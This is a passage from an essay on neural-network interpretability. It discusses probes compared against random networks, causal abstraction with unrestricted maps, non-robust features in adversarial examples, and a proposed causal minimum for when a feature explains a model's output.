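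The paper applies the test to probes with B = 100. At every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks. A third experiment tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The model's input embeddings already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Trained layers raised this slightly, while random layers lowered it to about 38%, and the difference was clear by the final layer. The model therefore seems to learn something about location beyond what its embeddings contain, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

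A trained model may still use a feature that fails this test. The paper notes that much of the information about parts of speech is in the embeddings and survives random layers, and a trained model may well use information it did not have to compute. The comparison with random networks shows only that a feature's good score is not evidence that the model uses it. Finding out whether the model uses the feature requires an intervention.

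Interventions have their own difficulties, which the paper illustrates with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two hidden units, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing one unit changes nothing, because the other still carries the signal. A researcher who only removes one unit at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. But setting either unit to 1 when X is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Only the explanation that includes both units predicts all these results.

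### When the map does the work

Causal abstraction compares interventions on a network with interventions on a simpler model. It cannot reliably exclude features the network does not use unless the map between the network and the simpler model is restricted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm that gives the right outputs fits almost any network that also gives them.

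For example, a small hypothetical network computes XOR from two inputs using a single hidden number h, and outputs 1 if h is above 0.5.

| a | b | h | "a or b" | "a and b" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose somebody claims that the network first works out "a or b" and "a and b", and then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is not. Every input has its own value of h, so a look-up table can translate h into the two intermediate values. Now the researcher tests the claim by running the input (0, 0) and copying in "a and b" from the input (1, 1). The algorithm is then in a state that no input produces, with "a and b" true and "a or b" false, and it predicts an output of 0. The table only has to translate this state into some number below 0.5, such as 0.2, and the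 network duly outputs 0. The claim passes. A different table would do the same for the claim that the network stores a and b and compares them. (The theorem's maps must also be reversible, which takes a little more bookkeeping.)

The theorem relies on five assumptions:

- There are no more possible inputs than there are whole numbers, which is true of texts.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations, in every layer.
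- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption lets the table identify the input, and the third guarantees that there is a number to translate into. Sutter and colleagues argue that both are realistic for language models but accept that either can fail.

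Proving that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so they also trained maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben were in the shop, and Ben handed a drink to", where the right answer is "Anna". With a sufficiently complex map, an algorithm for this task fitted randomly initialised Pythia models perfectly. It also fitted the two smallest trained models, though less well. Those models cannot do the task at all, so the map had evidently learned to do it. But training a map does not always produce a good fit. In another experiment, one algorithm never fitted better than about 50%, apparently because the map was too small.

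These results raise again two problems from the philosophy of laws and explanation. Lewis's predicate F made a system simple by packing a description of the whole world into one word. Similarly, a map can make an algorithm fit a model because the map itself contains the computation. Kitcher and Salmon objected that a relevance relation without limits lets anything explain anything, and the same is true of a map without limits.

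Several restrictions could help. The most common allows only linear maps, which cannot contain a look-up table. In the largest model tested, linear maps fit better over the course of training, roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they store some of it nonlinearly. A second option is to report how complex a map each explanation needs and prefer explanations that need simpler maps. Researchers had the same debate about probes some years ago and never agreed on how to weigh complexity against accuracy.

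The third option, testing on new cases, seems the most promising. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, the fit was poor. A look-up table would fail in this way, but a genuine mechanism for choosing between two people should work for any names the model can handle. Someone who wants only to predict the effects of interventions on familiar names can still use the complex map, but that purpose does not make the map an explanation, because it has only memorised the results.

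### Pandas, gibbons and lens flares

Other features have large effects on a model, but no one can label them. The best-known case comes from image classifiers. Researchers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people notice no difference, yet a network will classify it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Most researchers at first thought that such *adversarial examples* exploited noise the network had picked up from its training pictures.

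Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts how work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues changed this view in 2019. They trained networks only on adversarial images, and these networks did well on ordinary photographs they had never received. For example, a training photograph of a dog, altered so that another network classified it as a cat, was labelled "cat", so it looked mislabelled to a person. The networks could only have learned about real cats from the alterations. Ilyas and colleagues also removed the *non-robust* features, which such alterations exploit, from a set of training pictures. Networks trained on the resulting pictures were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary ones. The features that people cannot see were therefore helping the networks classify pictures correctly.

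Several research groups then published comments on the study, and even the sceptics reproduced and extended its results. One commentator, Gabriel Goh, distinguished two kinds of non-robust feature. Some are groups of weak clues that become reliable in combination, while others mix a useful feature that people could recognise with a useless one. In a separate study, people shown adversarial images guessed the network's label more often than chance. Some of these features may therefore be partly readable.

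Buckner asks whether such features are real properties of the things in the pictures or *artefacts*, which are products of the method. Unlike noise, artefacts can be useful for prediction. A lens flare in a photograph helps show where the light came from, although there was no glowing disc in the scene. In an example from Buckner's own life, sunlight flickering through the trees on one cycling route reliably gave him a visual migraine, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had these migraines nowhere else during his time in Germany, so seeing the jagged shape there always meant he was in that forest, even though the shape was not a property of the forest.

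A property that people cannot recognise is not necessarily an artefact. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to us may contain contrasts that matter to a mate. Buckner suggests checking whether very different methods find the same feature and, above all, whether intervening on it changes anything. Treating the migraine would not change the trees, but changing a surface's colour affects how much sunlight it absorbs, so colour passes this test in climate science.

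He also argues that what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose. The director J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares on purpose, so there they are not defects. His intention does affect whether we should call them defects, but the flares still came from the lens or the computer, and a viewer who took one for a weapon would still be wrong. His example from signal processing is more instructive. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal with a sum of smooth waves, the result overshoots near the jump. Engineers can use the overshoot to locate the jump, but it would mislead them about how high the signal goes.

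When we explain a *model*, it may not matter whether a feature is an artefact. If a cyclist in a forest stops because of a migraine, the migraine explains why he stopped, even though it is not a property of the forest. A pattern in the pixels may be the reason a network answered "gibbon", even if it is no guide to what makes an animal a gibbon. A zoologist and an engineer can therefore agree about the pattern's role in the network even if they disagree about whether it is worth studying.

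An explanation that cites a pattern people cannot read may give nobody much understanding. People can point to the pattern and predict what will happen if it changes, but they cannot describe it in words. That is a serious limitation for an audience, and perhaps a reason to build models that rely on other features. But a more readable explanation can still be wrong. If the network answers "gibbon" because of the pattern, it is false to say that it did so because of the animal's long arms.

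### What making a difference requires

The proposed minimum needs a more exact statement. As with other why-questions, it should include a contrast and a range of inputs:

*A feature helps to explain why a model gives one output rather than another, over some range of inputs, only if some intervention on the feature would change the odds between those outputs for an input in that range.*

The non-robust features meet this condition, but the migraine does not meet it as an explanation of the trees. The condition does not depend on whether people can read the feature. It has to refer to *some* intervention, not to removal in particular, because the network with two copies of its input uses both A and B, and removing only one of them would not reveal that.

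The condition is trivial to meet unless researchers restrict how they specify a feature's location. With a complicated enough look-up table, an intervention on "a and b" changes the output exactly as predicted, even though the network has only the number h. The rule for locating a feature should therefore be simple enough that the network, rather than the rule, does the computation, and it should stay the same for new inputs.

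Even then, the condition is easy to meet, because a large enough push in almost any direction changes a model's output in some way. SAEs with random directions did fairly well at editing facts about cities. A researcher who claims that a latent matters should compare it with random directions of the same length and predict which outputs will change.

The giraffe latent would probably meet this minimum when the question is why the model drew a giraffe rather than an elephant. I see no reason to exclude it there, because the activations it describes do make the difference. It fails when the question is how the later layers would draw an animal that nobody had asked for. The minimum excludes features the model does not use, but it does not distinguish between two descriptions that both have the right effects.

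One could object that some purposes might justify including a feature the model does not use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes every explanation as the answer to a declared list of questions about a network. People choose the questions, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of error according to their purposes, and finding the best explanation is then "an objective inference problem". If the list includes only questions about what the network does on ordinary inputs, a feature that always accompanies an output but has no effect on it could score perfectly.

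But such a list contains no question about *why* the network gives that output. The paper says that many interpretability claims concern interventions and need causal evidence, and that removing questions from the list can never reduce the number of explanations that answer the remaining ones perfectly. A narrow purpose therefore makes it easier for an unused feature to pass, but the feature still does not cause the output.

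### Purposes for which the minimum is too strict

Some good uses of features do not involve explaining a model's behaviour, and the minimum should not apply to them. A researcher who uses a model to learn about its data needs latents that mark real patterns in the data. Rajiv Movva, for example, used features in his work on headlines to explain what readers do. Someone studying which animals people ask for would find the giraffe latent more useful than a variable for furriness. Even an untrained network might work if it preserved enough of the text's structure. The researcher would still need to check the results, but against new texts or readers rather than by changing activations.

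Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and a probe can read an applicant's religion from the model's activations, although no decision depends on it. The feature does not explain why the model refused anyone. But it matters to a regulator whose questions go beyond the model's present behaviour, such as what a thief could learn from stored activations, or whether further training might lead the model to start using the information.

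Exploratory work also needs more freedom, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such work from the paper's rules. If an auditor follows up a latent that the model turns out not to use, the auditor loses only time, as long as nobody reports the latent as a cause before testing it.

Buckner has a more general doubt about causal tests, which is that some sciences cannot intervene on what they study and may have to accept a pattern as real because it holds up across many different situations. That standard is reasonable for claims about the world but less convincing for claims about a network, since researchers can change any activation and run the network again. His example of protein folding involves both kinds of claim. Some researchers suspect that neural networks predict how a protein folds from complex patterns spread along the whole molecule, which people may never be able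 to grasp. An experiment on the network can settle whether such a pattern affects its prediction, but testing whether the pattern affects the fold itself requires laboratory work, and the answers could differ.
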